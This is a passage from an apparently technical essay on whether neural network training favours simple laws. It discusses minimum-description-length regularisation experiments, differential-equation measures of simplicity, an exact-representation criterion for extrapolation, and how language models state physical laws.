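They then computed the loss of many networks near the hand-built one, along two random directions in the space of weights. The hand-built network was not at a minimum of the usual loss, even with penalties on the size of the weights. When the penalty was instead the length of the network's description, it was at a minimum. (Two directions are enough to show that a point is not a minimum, but they cannot prove that it is one.)

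Other networks have a lower value of the usual loss than the exact one because the training strings are a finite sample. If the a's stop after the third one slightly more often in the sample than in the true distribution, a network can lower its loss by reproducing that difference. This is better evidence for the argument's conclusion than any failure on x², because the LSTM could represent the rule exactly and other networks still had a lower loss.

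Penalties on weight size don't fix this, because a small number can have a long description. Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction and encode its sign, numerator and denominator, using 2k + 1 bits for a whole number with k binary digits. The weight 0.4, or 2/5, takes 13 bits, while 0.02234, or 1117/50,000, takes 57. Yet a penalty on squared weights is about 320 times as large for 0.4 as for 0.02234.

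In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) extended the test to six small artificial languages. For each language, they started from a network that predicted the next symbol with exactly the right probabilities, then searched for a better one under different penalties. The description-length score adds the bits needed to encode the network to the bits needed to encode the data using the network's predictions. This score changes in jumps as the weights change, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. They instead used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the networks that score best.

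For the strings of a's and b's, the exact network takes 139 bits and encodes the training data in another 1,531.8, for a total of 1,670.8. A search without a penalty found a network that takes 430 bits and encodes the data in 1,488.2. This network is 291 bits larger than the exact one but encodes the data in 43.6 fewer bits. Ordinary training loss measures only how well a network encodes the data, so it favors the larger network.

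The next table covers searches that could change the weights but not the architecture. It shows the percentage by which the final network's test loss exceeded the best possible loss.

| Language | Penalty on encoded length | Penalty on absolute weights | Penalty on squared weights | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then as many b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Equal runs of a's, b's and c's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
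| Matched brackets, one kind | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Matched brackets, two kinds | 0.0 | 2.8 | 11.2 | 19.5 |
| Nested sums of 1s | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 21.3 |
| Tiny fragment of English | 0.8 | 12.7 | 39.3 | 38.4 |

With the length penalty, training mostly kept the network at the exact solution or led it to a shorter equivalent. The other settings did little harm on the two simplest languages but much more on the last three.

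Abudy and colleagues also ran gradient descent from the exact solution for the first three languages. Without a penalty, the gap on the test data grew by at most 0.2 percentage points. With penalties on the weights, it grew by up to 4.2 points, but these penalties were heavy enough to worsen even the fit to the training data in five of six runs. The weights' descriptions became at least twenty times longer in every run, though almost any small step has that effect. Moving a weight from 0.4 to 0.401 lengthens its code from 13 to 41 bits.

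These test scores are weak evidence about extrapolation. The test set for the a's and b's included very long strings, but each string was weighted by its probability, so strings with more than 20 a's made up less than 0.1% of the total weight. For brackets, the test strings had at most 10 symbols, while training strings could have up to 200. The drift away from the exact probabilities is real, but the mistake at 73 a's is a clearer example of failed extrapolation.

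A length penalty can also lead to an exact solution from a random start. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) evolved 125,000 small networks for 25,000 generations under this kind of score. On an addition task with 100 training examples, the best evolved network got every test answer right. The best of 84 configurations of standard recurrent networks got 74.9% right, or 79.4% with 400 examples. The evolved networks were small enough for Lan and colleagues to prove them correct for any input on several tasks, including addition. On equal runs of four different letters, however, the best evolved network got only 68.6% right with 100 training examples, against 99.8% for a standard network. With 500 examples, the best evolved network reached 99.9%.

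The shortest description isn't always the law either. When Abudy and colleagues let the search change the architecture as well, the search replaced the exact network for two kinds of brackets with one that was 2% worse on the test data. The new network took 327 bits, compared with 490 for the shortest exact one found, and needed only about 9 more bits to encode the training data. On the data available, then, the law was not the simplest explanation in this language for describing networks. More data would favour the exact network, because its advantage in fit grows with every example while its extra length stays the same.

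### Simplicity as the size of a differential equation

Dakhmouche and Gorji measure a function's simplicity by counting the bits needed to write down a differential equation that it satisfies. For example, the sine satisfies y″ = −y, and x² satisfies (y′)² = 4y. A tanh or sigmoid network also satisfies such an equation, but the order of the equation's highest derivative can be as large as the number of hidden units, which is 48 for three layers of 16. By this measure, many physical laws are much simpler than the networks that approximate them.

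However, a differential equation can have many solutions. Both 5 sin(x + 1) and the constant 0 satisfy y″ = −y, so a complete description also needs starting values. The measure also makes tanh very simple, since tanh satisfies y′ = 1 − y², so it would not necessarily favour a periodic continuation over one that levels off.

Dakhmouche and Gorji argue that a model extrapolates better if its parts satisfy different kinds of equations. To test this, they replaced a standard sigmoid network with a sum of networks of different depths. The mean squared error beyond the training data fell from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine, from 1.592 to 0.416 on a more complicated periodic function, and from 0.218 to 0.149 on a quadratic. It rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on tanh. The standard network is a weak baseline on the sine, because its error of 1.172 is higher than that of a model that always answers zero, which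 is at most 1.

On electricity data, the combined network's error was 23% lower for the shortest extrapolation window but only 1% lower for the longest. The network still consists of sigmoid units, so its output must eventually level off. Its training loss doesn't include equation length, so the experiment shows the effect of a different architecture but doesn't show that training can be made to prefer short equations.

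### Exact representation

Rocha and colleagues explain the failures without appealing to a preference for simplicity. According to their criterion, a system generalises to an input outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses there is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. The parts and operations of the representation must correspond to those of the process, so that the two agree on every input by construction. A line of code that squares x meets this standard, apart from rounding, but an approximation made of straight line segments does not, however small its error. The criterion applies only to what the system runs at prediction time, so the system may find the right structure by any method, including gradient descent.

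The criterion also predicts which outputs of a mixed system will fail. An output has the limits of every fitted component that the system uses to calculate it. Rocha and colleagues tested this on the function 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin. One group of networks received only r, so they treated all directions alike. Their error was 0.049 on familiar inputs and 0.046 at new angles, but 4.88 at new distances, where the fitted part of the calculation mattered. Ordinary networks had an error of 2.42 at those distances.

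If Rocha and colleagues are right, we can't infer what training prefers from failures on x², because the network could not represent the law. But their account doesn't explain the LSTM that failed at 73 a's, since that network could represent the counting rule exactly.

Rocha and colleagues say that their criterion is not a theorem. It would be refuted, for example, by a system that relies on a fitted approximation of a process that is not piecewise linear, yet stays exact under shifts chosen to break it. The grid agents of the previous section appear to satisfy the criterion rather than refute it, because their state diagrams match the schoolbook method. They are evidence that gradient descent can reach an equivalent structure, at least when the training data record every step.

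### Data that leave the law open

The data may also be too weak to identify the law. Proposition 1 of Aguilar and colleagues shows this for candidate functions that differ little relative to the noise. Training could still prefer simple functions in this case, but the explanation weakens the claim that the law is the simplest function, since x² and 4^(x−1) are about equally short.

A few measurements just outside the window can help more. Aguilar and colleagues consider two laws whose gap grows at a rate of at least r beyond the edge of the window. If ε is their root-mean-square gap inside the window, a strip of width

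√3 · ε / r

just beyond the edge separates them at least as well, per measurement, as the whole window does. For x² and 4^(x−1) on the window from 1 to 2, ε is about 0.19 and r is about 1.55, so the strip only has to reach x = 2.21.

Whether data are sufficient also depends on the learner. Rocha and colleagues took 1,200 points from sin(x² + y²), at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the origin. A network with sine units reached a training loss 6 to 116 times lower than a ReLU network's, but its error at distances up to 4 was between 1.10 and 1.31, compared with 2.33 for the ReLU network. They also searched through formulas, scoring each by its fit and its number of parameters, a rough measure of description length. The search recovered sin(x² + y²) exactly from the same points. When they removed sine from the available operations, it returned a wrong formula with a much larger training error.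 Preferring short descriptions therefore led to the law when the available operations could express it briefly.

In other cases the data are sufficient but the search fails, as it often did with the arithmetic units. Such a failure is not evidence of any preference.

### Laws written as text

Language models seem to contradict the argument's conclusion, because they are also trained by gradient descent and can state laws. A current model can write out Kepler's third law, or a line of code that computes it, and the code works equally well at 0.1 AU and at 5,000 AU. Training has therefore produced the short law in a form that isn't limited to a particular range. In the terms of Rocha and colleagues, the fitted network selects the formula, but the computer running the code calculates the answer.

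A language model's training data, however, contains the formula itself, a short string of familiar symbols that appears in many textbooks. The example shows that a network trained by gradient descent can store a law people have already written down and retrieve it when needed, but not that training on numbers alone would lead a network to the law.

Evidence on whether language models can find a law in unlabelled numbers is mixed. GPT-3's preference for sequences with short formulas suggests that a model can favour a short rule it has to infer. But three language models from 2025, since replaced by much stronger ones, mostly failed to apply the inverse-square law to unlabelled orbits. The forecasting model TimesFM continued a polynomial as a sine wave, which suggests that it favours familiar patterns over short ones.

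Rocha and colleagues cite a more controlled comparison on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Researchers trained two models with the same architecture on the same problems, and the main difference was the form of the answer. One model wrote a Python program for each puzzle, which a computer then ran, and the other produced the answer grid directly. The model that wrote programs was better at precise calculations and at combining several concepts, while the other was better at fuzzier visual concepts. A model that writes programs can express a short rule as a short output and leave the calculation to the computer, but a model that outputs the grid has to carry out the rule within its own weights.
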